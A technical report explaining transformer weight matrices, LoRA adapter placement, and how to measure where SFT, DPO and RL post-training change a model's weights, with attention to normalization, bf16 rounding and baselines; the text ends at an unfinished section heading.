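# Where post-training changes a transformer's weights, and where to place adapter capacity

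## Transformer weight matrices, post-training and low-rank adapters

A large language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models use some form of the transformer, a stack of layers that each contain the same few kinds of large matrices. These matrices hold most of the model's parameters, which developers set in two phases. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text, and post-training then teaches the resulting base model to follow instructions, reason at length or decline certain requests. Post-training changes some matrices more than others. This matters to anyone adapting a model with limited computing resources, because methods suited to that train only a small number of parameters, and the user has to decide where to put them.

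Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta published in July 2024, is a convenient example because researchers have post-trained it in public, stage by stage, and its layers have the same parts as those of many later models. Newer open models have long outperformed it.

### One token's path through a layer

The model first looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each of its 32 layers then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Information passes between layers only through this stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying some result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into one score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in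 the vocabulary.

Every layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's using four matrices, the attention projections. The query matrix (q) maps the current token's vector to queries, and the key matrix (k) maps the vectors of that token and earlier tokens to keys. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The value matrix (v) maps each token's vector to values, which hold the content to pass along. The block averages the values using the weights, and the output matrix (o) maps the average back into the stream. This happens in 32 parallel heads, each working on vectors of 128 numbers.

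Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's q and k matrices determine which tokens it takes information from, while v and o separately determine what information it takes and how it writes that information. So a change to q can redirect a head to different tokens without changing what it would take from any given token.

In Llama, the k and v matrices are narrower than the other two attention matrices. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 query heads but 8 key/value heads, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. k and v therefore each produce 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers, while q produces 4,096. This saves memory during generation, when the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

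The MLP block works on each token separately. Its usual form today is SwiGLU, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

MLP(x) = W_down ( Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z), which is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. This report follows *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) in calling the three matrices gate, up and down. The gate and up matrices each expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The gate's output then scales each entry of the up matrix's output, shrinking some almost to zero, and the down matrix compresses the product back to 4,096. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with this design. Some older work on adapters assumes an MLP with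 two matrices and no gate, which affects comparisons of parameter counts.

The sizes for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B follow from these widths. The last column belongs to the low-rank adapters described further below.

| Matrix | Input width | Output width | Weights | Adapter parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8M | 8,192 |
| k | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4.2M | 5,120 |
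| v | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4.2M | 5,120 |
| o | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8M | 8,192 |
| **Attention** | | | **41.9M** | **26,624** |
| gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58.7M | 18,432 |
| up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58.7M | 18,432 |
| down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 58.7M | 18,432 |
| **MLP** | | | **176.2M** | **55,296** |

The MLP holds about 81% of a layer's matrix weights. Across 32 layers, each layer's seven matrices total 6.98 billion weights. Nearly all the rest of the model's eight billion parameters are in the input and output vocabulary matrices.

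Other models divide their weights similarly or have a larger share in the MLP. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B with the same hidden size as Llama and an MLP width of 12,288, so the MLP's share is about 78%. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The experts contain about 29 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters, so a statement about "the MLP" of such a model covers almost the whole network.

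### The stages of post-training and their deltas

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides post-training methods by whether the training text comes from outside the model or from the model's own current output. The three common stages differ in which source they use.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers from an outside source. It raises the probability of each token in the answer, and the loss normally excludes the prompt tokens.

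Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The older approach fitted a separate reward model to such preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reduced both steps to a single classification loss. For a prompt q with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻ the loss is

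−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|q) / π_ref(y⁺|q)] − β log [π(y⁻|q) / π_ref(y⁻|q)] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy (usually the SFT model), σ is the logistic function and β controls how far π may drift from the reference. Training widens the gap between the two answers relative to the reference, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for more.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model produces a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards for that prompt contribute nothing to the weight update.

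The stages also use very different amounts of data. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) trains OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through the full sequence, using 2.15 million question–answer pairs for SFT, 260,000 preference pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for RL.

What a stage did to a given matrix is its delta:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) applies the same subtraction to all of a model's parameters and calls the result a task vector. Computing deltas for each stage requires the intermediate checkpoints, which many developers do not release. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released checkpoints from a post-training run on Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Together with the base model, these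 give three deltas per matrix. The deltas add up exactly to the difference between the final model and the base, but their sizes need not add up to the size of that difference, since a later stage can partly undo an earlier one.

When a developer publishes only a base and a final model, the single available delta combines the changes from every post-training stage. Even a delta labeled with one stage can be ambiguous, because the order of stages varies. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B went through RL before DPO, and one line of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to RL with no SFT. An "RL delta" from that OLMo line starts from a model with different weights and behavior than the RL delta in Tülu 3 does. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining each of its 21 released deltas by its start and end checkpoints.

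### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change any weight, and the optimizer has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that most of this freedom goes unused. Their method leaves the pretrained matrix W frozen and trains a low-rank product beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W maps d_in numbers to d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. A LoRA adapter is therefore a delta of rank at most r. Training updates only A and B. Afterward, one can add the product BA to W and store a matrix of the original shape, so the adapted model runs no slower than before.

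The matrix BA is a sum of r terms, each the product of a column of B and a row of A. Each term responds to one direction in the input and adds along one direction in the output. A rank-1 adapter can therefore change the output only along a single line, by an amount that depends on one dot product with the input. A higher rank allows more independent adjustments. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank of up to 12,288. However, in *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, low-rank adapters in supervised training at first matched full fine-tuning and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

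The factor α/r keeps the learning rate comparable when r changes. According to Thinking Machines, each of the r terms has the same expected size at the first update, so dividing their sum by r gives an average, and the expected change to the weights does not depend on r. The company used α = 32 at every rank.

Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the pretrained one. If both matrices started at zero, neither would change, because the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′. Zeroing A and randomizing B would also work, but Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, found that zeros in B gave better results on average, probably because that choice allows larger learning rates. *Beyond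 Zero Initialization* (2025) reports that starting with random values in both matrices, which makes the product nonzero, can make training less sensitive to a learning rate that is too low, and that fine-tuning corrects the noise this adds to the pretrained weights. Starting the product at zero still makes sense if the model should stay close to its pretrained state.

Since A has r × d_in parameters and B has r × d_out, each unit of rank adds d_in + d_out parameters. For Llama's q matrix, that is 8,192 parameters, compared with the matrix's 16.8 million weights. Rank 1 on all seven matrices of a layer adds 81,920 parameters (26,624 for the four attention matrices and 55,296 for the three MLP matrices), or 2.6 million over the 32 layers.

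At a given rank, the number of adapter parameters grows with the sum of a matrix's two widths, whereas the number of weights grows with their product. An adapter with the same rank everywhere therefore distributes its parameters differently from the model. Attention has 19% of the weights in a layer but takes 32% of the adapter. The narrow k and v matrices get the most adapter capacity for their size. Rank 64 is a sixteenth of the highest rank a k matrix can have, but only a sixty-fourth of the highest rank a gate matrix can have.

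Published parameter counts do not always cover the same matrices. For rank-256 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines gives 0.25 billion parameters for attention only, 0.49 billion for the MLP only and 0.70 billion for both. The counts calculated from the table above are 0.22, 0.45 and 0.67 billion. A rank-256 adapter on the output vocabulary matrix would add about 0.03 billion parameters, roughly the difference in each case, so the company's figures probably include one.

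### Which matrices should change?

About 42 million trainable parameters are enough to give this model rank-16 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix of every layer, which is the all-linear placement. The same number allows rank 49 on the attention matrices alone, about rank 24 on the MLP matrices alone, or rank 32 on all of these matrices in half of the layers. The parameters can also be divided unevenly, matrix by matrix. Researchers disagree even about which module types (q, up and so on, each taken across all layers) should get adapters.

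Where to place an adapter can matter even when parameters are plentiful. A developer may want to add one behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, to a model that already reasons well, while disturbing its reasoning as little as possible. The developer then has to find matrices that can be changed to produce the new behaviour with the least damage to the model's other abilities.

Measuring where full fine-tuning moved the weights most is not enough to show which changes affect behaviour or where to place adapters. For an input x, a weight change ΔW changes the matrix's output by ΔW·x, so its effect depends on its direction as well as its size. A small ΔW that lines up with common inputs can alter every answer, while a large one has almost no effect if it acts on directions that real inputs rarely contain. The adapter rank needed to reproduce a change doesn't follow from its size either,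 since a small change spread over hundreds of directions needs a higher rank than a very large change of rank 1. The size of a change, its direction, its effect on behaviour and the rank needed to reproduce it therefore have to be measured separately.

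## How to measure where a weight change lies

Measuring where post-training changed a model takes five steps: picking two checkpoints, subtracting one from the other, choosing a measure, normalizing it for matrix size, and comparing the result with a baseline. The arithmetic is simple, but the choice made at each step can affect which matrices seem to have changed most.

### Choosing the two checkpoints

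The two checkpoints compared should be the ones immediately before and after the stage of interest. For DPO, the earlier checkpoint is the SFT model it started from, not the base model. SFT often changes the weights much more than DPO does, so a base-to-DPO delta can mostly reflect SFT. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the stages of OLMo 2 1B separately. The SFT delta was 9.8% of the size of the weights, and the DPO and RL deltas were each under 0.5%. If the SFT and DPO deltas point in unrelated directions, the squares of their sizes add, and the combined delta is at most √(9.8² + 0.5²) ≈ 9.81%. DPO then adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the total, whichever matrices it changed.

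A combined delta can also mislead when measuring direction. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) measured how strongly the changes to q and k line up with the main directions of those matrices' inputs, on a scale where 1 means a random orientation. For OLMo 2 7B, the value was 1.71 from base to SFT and 1.70 from base to DPO, but 2.67 for the DPO stage alone. For Tülu 3, the corresponding values were 2.17, 2.18 and 2.08, so the combined delta was a fair guide to the DPO stage. Without the SFT checkpoint, it is impossible to tell whether the combined delta is a fair guide. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) lists 29 stage-by-stage transitions in its main inventory and reports cumulative ones only in some appendices.

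A checkpoint labeled as the base model may not be the one that post-training started from. A simple check is the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which is 1 for identical matrices and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Altaf found a cosine of 0.00 across all 112 matrices between the released OLMo 2 1B base model and the SFT model that supposedly came from it. The SFT model had a cosine of 0.995 with a mid-training checkpoint published as a separate branch, which was evidently its real starting point.

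When two matrices have the same norm, the size of their difference relative to either one is √(2(1 − cosine)). A cosine of 0.995 corresponds to a change of 10%, which fits the 9.8% above, and a cosine of zero corresponds to a change of 141%. Long continued pretraining gives values in between. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) reports a cosine of about 0.64 between Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the general Qwen2.5 base model it was trained from. The effect of instruction tuning on such a coding model should therefore be measured by subtracting the weights of the coding base model, not those of the general one.

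### Subtracting and measuring

It is best to convert both copies to 32-bit numbers before subtracting, as Wang did, so that the subtraction adds no rounding error. Each pair of matrices then gives a ΔW with N = d_in × d_out entries. Five measures of ΔW are common.

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | ‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ ΔW_ij²) | How far the whole matrix moved |
| Relative norm | ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W_before‖ | How far it moved compared with its starting size |
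| Root-mean-square (RMS) change | ‖ΔW‖ / √N | How far a typical weight in it moved |
| Share of squared change | ‖ΔW_m‖² / Σ_k ‖ΔW_k‖² | How much of the model's total change lies in matrix m |
| Update sparsity | (number of unchanged entries) / N | What fraction of the weights kept their stored value |

The share uses squared norms because, unlike plain norms, they add up across matrices. For example, if two matrices move by 3 and 4, their combined movement is 5, not 7. Adding the squares for the matrices in a module type or layer gives its share.

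Averaging relative norms takes more care. Wang's figure for a layer is the plain mean of the relative norms of all its parts, including the normalization layers. For Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version, the layer figures average 0.045. In each layer's mean, a normalization vector of 4,096 weights counts as much as a gate matrix of 58.7 million. If seven matrices each changed by 5% and two normalization vectors stayed fixed, the mean would be 3.9%. The alternative is to pool all the weights and divide the square root of the summed squared changes by the square root of the summed squared weights, in which case large matrices dominate the result.

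Update sparsity doesn't measure how far weights moved. A weight that moved to the next representable value counts the same as one that doubled, so two matrices can have equal update sparsity but very different update norms.

### Normalizing for the size of the matrix

A large matrix can have a large delta just because it has many entries. Suppose every weight in Llama-3.1-8B's layers moved by the same distance δ. A matrix with N weights would have a squared change of Nδ², and the MLP would hold about 81% of the total because it holds about 81% of the weights. An MLP share of 81% therefore doesn't show that the change is concentrated in the MLP. If attention held 30% of the squared change instead of the expected 19%, its weights would have moved about a third farther than the MLP's, since (0.30/0.19) / (0.70/0.81) ≈ 1.8 and √1.8 ≈ 1.34.

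Papers often report each component's share of the change without the weight counts needed for this comparison. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) measures where a trained update lies in a model that combines attention with Mamba layers, a recurrent alternative to attention. The input projections of the Mamba layers held 52% of the squared change, the shared experts 43% and attention 6%. It's impossible to tell from these figures alone whether attention's share is low because its weights moved little or because its matrices are small.

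The same problem arises between single matrices. The norms and starting sizes below are invented, but the matrix shapes are Llama's.

| Matrix | Norm of ΔW | RMS change per weight | RMS size of the starting weights | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0.90 | 1.17 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.012 | 0.98% |
| q | 0.50 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.020 | 0.61% |
| k | 0.35 | 1.71 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.030 | 0.57% |

The raw norm of the change is largest for up, then q, then k. Dividing each norm by the square root of the matrix's number of weights (about 7,663 for up, 4,096 for q and 2,048 for k) reverses the order to k, q, up. Dividing the raw norm by the norm of the original matrix instead gives up, q, k again, because the k weights in this example were large to begin with.

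All three rankings are correct. The raw norm shows where most of the change is, which is useful when, for instance, compressing a delta for storage. RMS change is the fairest comparison of how far training moved individual weights, and the relative norm compares the change with the size of the original weights. A claim that "k changed most" means little unless it specifies the measure.

### Update sparsity and bf16 rounding

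The count of unchanged weights, which seems the simplest of the five measures, depends heavily on the number format. A bf16 number has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. The fraction bits divide the range between one power of two and the next into 128 equal steps, so the steps are wider for larger weights. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, where the spacing between stored values is 2⁻¹³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. A weight of 0.001 lies between 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻⁹, where the spacing is 2⁻¹⁷ ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁶.

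Rounding goes to the nearest stored value, so a weight near 0.02 keeps its value until the accumulated change reaches about half a step, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. The same change would move a weight near 0.001 by eight stored values. The Adam optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per update, and a typical learning rate for RL is 3 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, the larger weight would need about 20 updates in the same direction before its stored value changed, and the smaller one would need two.

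*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports this effect in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% had the same bf16 value afterward. The median weight magnitude in these models was between 0.01 and 0.02. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports the same effect for Qwen3-8B, where most weights have magnitudes between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ and most single updates have magnitudes between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Only 1.27% of the weights that changed in 32-bit precision also changed in bf16.

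Whether the hidden updates survive depends on the training setup. Usually the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate until they cross a rounding boundary. If the only copy is in bf16, the hidden updates are lost. Altaf's first training runs stored the weights this way, and 77–98% of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded those runs because the measurements mostly reflected rounding.

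Rounding also distorts the changes that survive, because it turns a small change into either nothing or a full step. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* reports a cosine similarity of only 0.26 between the trained low-rank update and the change that reached the model's bf16 weights. In a version of the model that uses a 4-bit format for some weights, the similarity is 0.12.

Measured sparsity thus depends partly on the number format in which the weights are stored. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) finds it weak in 32-bit precision, stronger in bf16 and strongest in an 8-bit format. But rounding does not fully explain the sparsity. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made most of it disappear by raising the learning rate, but they also found that separate RL runs from one model visibly changed many of the same weights. They conclude that training tends to change certain regions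 of the weights and that bf16 makes this bias look like sparsity. The next section gives the measured levels for each training stage.

The rule for calling a weight "unchanged" matters as well. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, use an absolute tolerance:

|w_after − w_before| ≤ 10⁻⁵

The rule catches every real change to bf16 weights above about 0.002, because neighboring stored values there are at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ apart, which is more than the tolerance. It misses some real changes to smaller weights. A weight near 0.001 that moves to the next stored value changes by 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ and counts as unchanged. A weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ also counts as unchanged, although Zhu and colleagues put those two values about 134 steps apart.

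In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues make the same comparisons at several tolerances, and the effect of the tolerance varies greatly between models. Relaxing it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ raises the sparsity of the weight change from 71.8% to 96.0% for a 7B Eurus model trained with the preference method KTO, but only from 68.1% to 68.5% for a DeepSeek model trained with GRPO. For the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, sparsity rises from 76.0% to 81.4%, so its weight change is sparser than the Eurus model's only at the stricter tolerance.

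Zhu and colleagues use a relative test instead:

|w_after − w_before| ≤ η · max(|w_after|, |w_before|), with η = 10⁻³

For bf16 weights, testing whether two values differ by 0.1% or less is equivalent to testing whether they are exactly equal. Values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are spaced 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart, so two different values differ by at least 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.4% of the larger one. The equality test is simpler to explain. On 32-bit checkpoints the two tests are not equivalent, because the relative test would treat real changes smaller than 0.1% as no change.

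### Comparing with a baseline

The natural baseline for a share of squared change is the share expected if every weight moved by the same amount. Other measures need a baseline from a random matrix or a control run.

Two reasonable measures of a weight change's rank can give opposite impressions. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and counted the directions with at least 1% of the strength of the strongest. The weight changes averaged 97% of the maximum count, which suggests they were very diffuse, but pure noise scored 99.6%. Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, gives more weight to the strongest directions. On that measure, the weight changes scored 9.7% of the maximum and noise scored 43.6%. The two results differ because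 the weight changes had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

Comparing a weight delta with noise is a weak test. The difference between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints had a stable rank of 7.7%, almost the same as the 8.0% of the real SFT delta. A better control is a second training run that matches the first except for the content under study. Altaf trained one model with DPO and a control on the same pairs, but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half, which removes any net preference. On new pairs, the first model favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is about chance. Yet the two deltas had the same overall size and nearly the same stable rank. The experiment used one small model and fairly weak preference training, but it suggests that a pattern in DPO deltas may come from the training procedure and have little to do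 with the preferences.

Matching the size of a change in every matrix doesn't reproduce its effect either. Altaf added random deltas to the Qwen3-0.6B base model, matching the norm of the real post-training delta in each matrix. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the model with the real delta scored 64.5%. Every measure of size based on the Frobenius norm is identical for the two kinds of delta.

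Differences between layers or module types also need an error estimate. Matrices in the same layer are not independent, so Altaf resampled whole layers to get intervals. These intervals cover variation within one run only. Measuring how much the pattern varies between runs requires a second training run with a new random seed.

### Why gradient norms are not deltas

The delta is the sum of hundreds or thousands of optimizer steps. A gradient gives the slope of the loss at one moment, and the optimizer transforms it before updating the weights. The gradient norms that training software often logs for each matrix are therefore not a reliable guide to where the weights changed.

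Adam, the usual optimizer, changes a weight at each step by

−η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where η is here the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square and ε is a tiny constant. For a steady gradient the ratio is close to 1 in size, whatever the gradient's magnitude. A weight with a constant gradient of 0.01 and another with a constant gradient of 0.0001 both move by about η per step, although the first contributes a hundred times as much to the norm. If a gradient keeps switching sign, m̂ stays near zero and the weight hardly moves, while the logged norm remains high. Ruscio and Thompson add that weight decay, which shrinks weights in proportion to their current value, changes them with no gradient at all.

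Wang tested whether gradients predict weight change in Gemma-2-2B. For each of the 26 layers, Wang compared the base model's gradient norm, relative to the size of the weights, with one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's base and instruct weights. The correlation was −0.12, which is essentially none. The test was limited because the gradients came from 12 generic texts rather than the real training data, which Google has not published. Still, the result does not support substituting a quick gradient measurement for a weight delta.

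### Signs of a misleading measurement

Several patterns in the results should prompt a second look:

- The relative norm is around 1.4 in every matrix. The checkpoints are probably unrelated. Values of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, which Wang found for Qwen's coding and math models, point to long continued pretraining between the two.
- The weights differ greatly but the outputs do not. One can reorder the hidden units of an MLP, or move a scaling factor from a normalization layer into the next matrix, without changing what the model computes. When Wang reordered the units in one Qwen2.5-1.5B layer, the cosine of its MLP to the instruct version dropped from about 1.000 to 0.002. Rescaling of the second kind inflated the relative change in attention 7- to 23-fold. A tool that converts only one of the two checkpoints to another file format could cause either problem.
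- A whole module type shows exactly zero change. The developer may have frozen it, or trained adapters on other matrices only. The zero then reflects a decision made before training.
- The ranking of module types follows their number of weights, or reverses under another normalization.
- The delta has many exact zeros and yet nearly full rank. Rounding errors scattered over a matrix add many weak directions. Altaf simulated bf16 rounding and asked how many of a delta's directions were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce. For most released models it was over 90%, but for OLMo 2 1B it was 13% in the DPO stage and 3% in the RL stage.

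## Which layers and weights change in supervised, preference and reinforcement training

SFT moves a model's weights much farther than DPO or RL does. *What a Weight Update Buys* reports that SFT deltas among released checkpoints are 15–16% of the norm of the starting weights. DPO deltas are about 0.01–0.1%, and five RL runs moved the OLMo 3 7B base model by 0.06–0.15%.

The small deltas have large effects for their size. The same paper estimates how much each delta changes the model's next-token probabilities and divides that by the effect of random weight changes of the same size. The ratio is about 5 for SFT, 400–1,500 for RL and 400–23,000 for DPO. Part of any apparent difference between SFT and RL deltas may come from how far training moved the weights.

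### SFT moves the upper layers farthest

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) is a large controlled study of SFT. It used 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten English datasets of general instructions, code, mathematics and older language-processing tasks. Of 1,070 training runs, 1,059 finished and the rest ran out of memory. Some runs used full fine-tuning and others LoRA, mostly on only 1,000 examples. The results mainly cover ten of the models because the other two were evaluated under inconsistent conditions.

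In the training runs, layers nearer the output moved farther from the base model. Across runs, the correlation between how far a layer moved and how much accuracy improved on the benchmarks peaks at a depth of about 0.6, on a scale from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. That would be around layer 19 of 32 in a Llama model. The correlation is weaker toward both ends. The changes in the middle layers were also the most similar from one base model to another.

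The correlation is across runs, not across layers within a run. It shows that the distance moved at depth 0.6 predicts a run's results better than the distance moved near the top, which could help with monitoring training. It does not show that moving the middle layers caused the gains, because the runs also differed in their data. FLAN, a collection of older question-answering and comprehension tasks, lowered scores on most benchmarks, while the instruction datasets Alpaca and UltraChat generally raised them. If training on FLAN also moved the middle layers less, the correlation would appear even if the useful changes were in other layers.

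A weak correlation near the output doesn't make those layers unimportant either. If every successful run needed the same large change there, perhaps to produce answers in the right format, the runs would hardly differ in those layers, and the correlation would be low even though the change was necessary.

At each layer, Harada and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the training texts' embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe where a point lies among its neighbors. The base and fine-tuned models had nearly the same values in the lower half, but the fine-tuned model's values were clearly higher from depth 0.6 to the output. This fits the correlation, but it does not show which weights are responsible, because the residual stream carries the effects of earlier changes upward. A difference that becomes visible at depth 0.6 may have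 started lower down.

A newer study confirms the growth toward the top. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared released base and SFT checkpoints of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they combined the changes to the four attention projections into one distance:

√(‖ΔW_q‖² + ‖ΔW_k‖² + ‖ΔW_v‖² + ‖ΔW_o‖²)

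Within each model, these matrices have the same shapes in every layer, so the raw distances can be compared without dividing by the number of weights. The distances were largest in the top layers. The measure leaves out the MLP. The 1B result also needs checking, because Altaf found that the released 1B base and SFT checkpoints have unrelated weights. If Zhao and colleagues subtracted those two, the difference would not show what SFT changed.

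The researchers also tested whether the layers that change most are the best ones to train. On OLMo 2 7B, LoRA adapters in the middle layers alone reached 37.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 28% for standard LoRA. Training only the bottom or top fifth of the layers did worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose which layers could change. But the layers where an adapter learned this task best may differ from those where full fine-tuning makes its useful changes.

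The depth at which internal vectors start to differ depends on the measure. Zhao and colleagues used centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. For OLMo 2 32B, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94. This drop is much closer to the output than Harada's 0.6. The results don't contradict each other, because the two measures respond to different features of the vectors, but 0.6 is not a general boundary between the layers SFT changes and those it leaves alone.

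### DPO and RL leave most stored weights unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the share of weights that training left unchanged in released models. It was 6–15% in three SFT stages, and 68.5–96.0% in models trained with DPO, related preference methods or RL. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained directly from the base model with more than 8,000 steps of RL, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged, so neither a preceding SFT stage nor a short run is necessary for most weights to stay the same.

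In a DPO model and a model trained with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, nearly all layers and matrices had a similar share of unchanged weights. The exception was layer normalization, whose weights hardly changed. Rounding may explain much of this, because normalization weights are typically far larger than matrix weights, and larger bf16 values are spaced further apart (0.0039 near 0.5). At the learning rate Mukherjee and colleagues used for their own DPO and PRIME runs (5 × 10⁻⁷), a weight near 0.5 would need nearly 4,000 updates in the same direction before its stored value changed.

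RL changes far fewer weights than SFT, and Mukherjee and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the training data. RL trains on answers that the model has just produced. The model already gives these answers a high probability, so it needs little adjustment to make them more likely. To check this, they looked at cases where the usual pairing of method and data is reversed. SFT on correct answers that the model itself had generated left 91.2% of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left less than 8% unchanged in Zephyr-7B-beta. A penalty for drifting from the reference model made almost no difference, as GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

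Learning rates probably explain part of the difference too. *What a Weight Update Buys* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with both SFT and DPO, storing the weights only in bf16. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 99% of the weights never changed, compared with 90–91% at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 36–46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. In these runs, the learning rate affected this share far more than the choice between SFT and DPO. Among the larger studies, Harada and colleagues used a rate of 10⁻⁵ for full SFT, twenty times the rate in Mukherjee's DPO and PRIME runs.

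Rounding can also produce the sparse weight changes seen in a released model when training keeps a 32-bit master copy. *What a Weight Update Buys* repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice with such a copy, using a different order of examples each time. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights had the same value as before training, compared with 47.9% in the released DPO model.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether it is enough to train only the weights that change. They trained a model normally and recorded which weights had changed by the end. They repeated the run from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and settings, but set the gradients of the unchanged weights to zero. The resulting model matched the first on 94.0% of its weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. It also scored slightly higher, averaging 41.9% instead of 40.3% on five reasoning tests for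 DPO, and scoring 72.2% instead of 69.8% on MATH500 for PRIME.

The frozen weights match by design, which inflates the agreement between the two trained models. The released PRIME model kept 77.0% of its starting weights. If the test run was similar, the starting model would already have matched the fully trained one on 77% of weights. The 9.5% of weights that differed between the two trained models would then all be among the 23% that both runs trained, so about two-fifths of those would have ended at different values. With a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the two trained models matched completely, but many of the starting model's weights would probably match at that tolerance too.

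The accuracy results are more informative. They show that DPO and PRIME can work without updating most of the weights, at least when a full run has already identified which ones to train. Mukherjee and colleagues did not train a random set of the same size, so the results do not show that this particular set works better than a random one.

### Separate RL runs change many of the same weights

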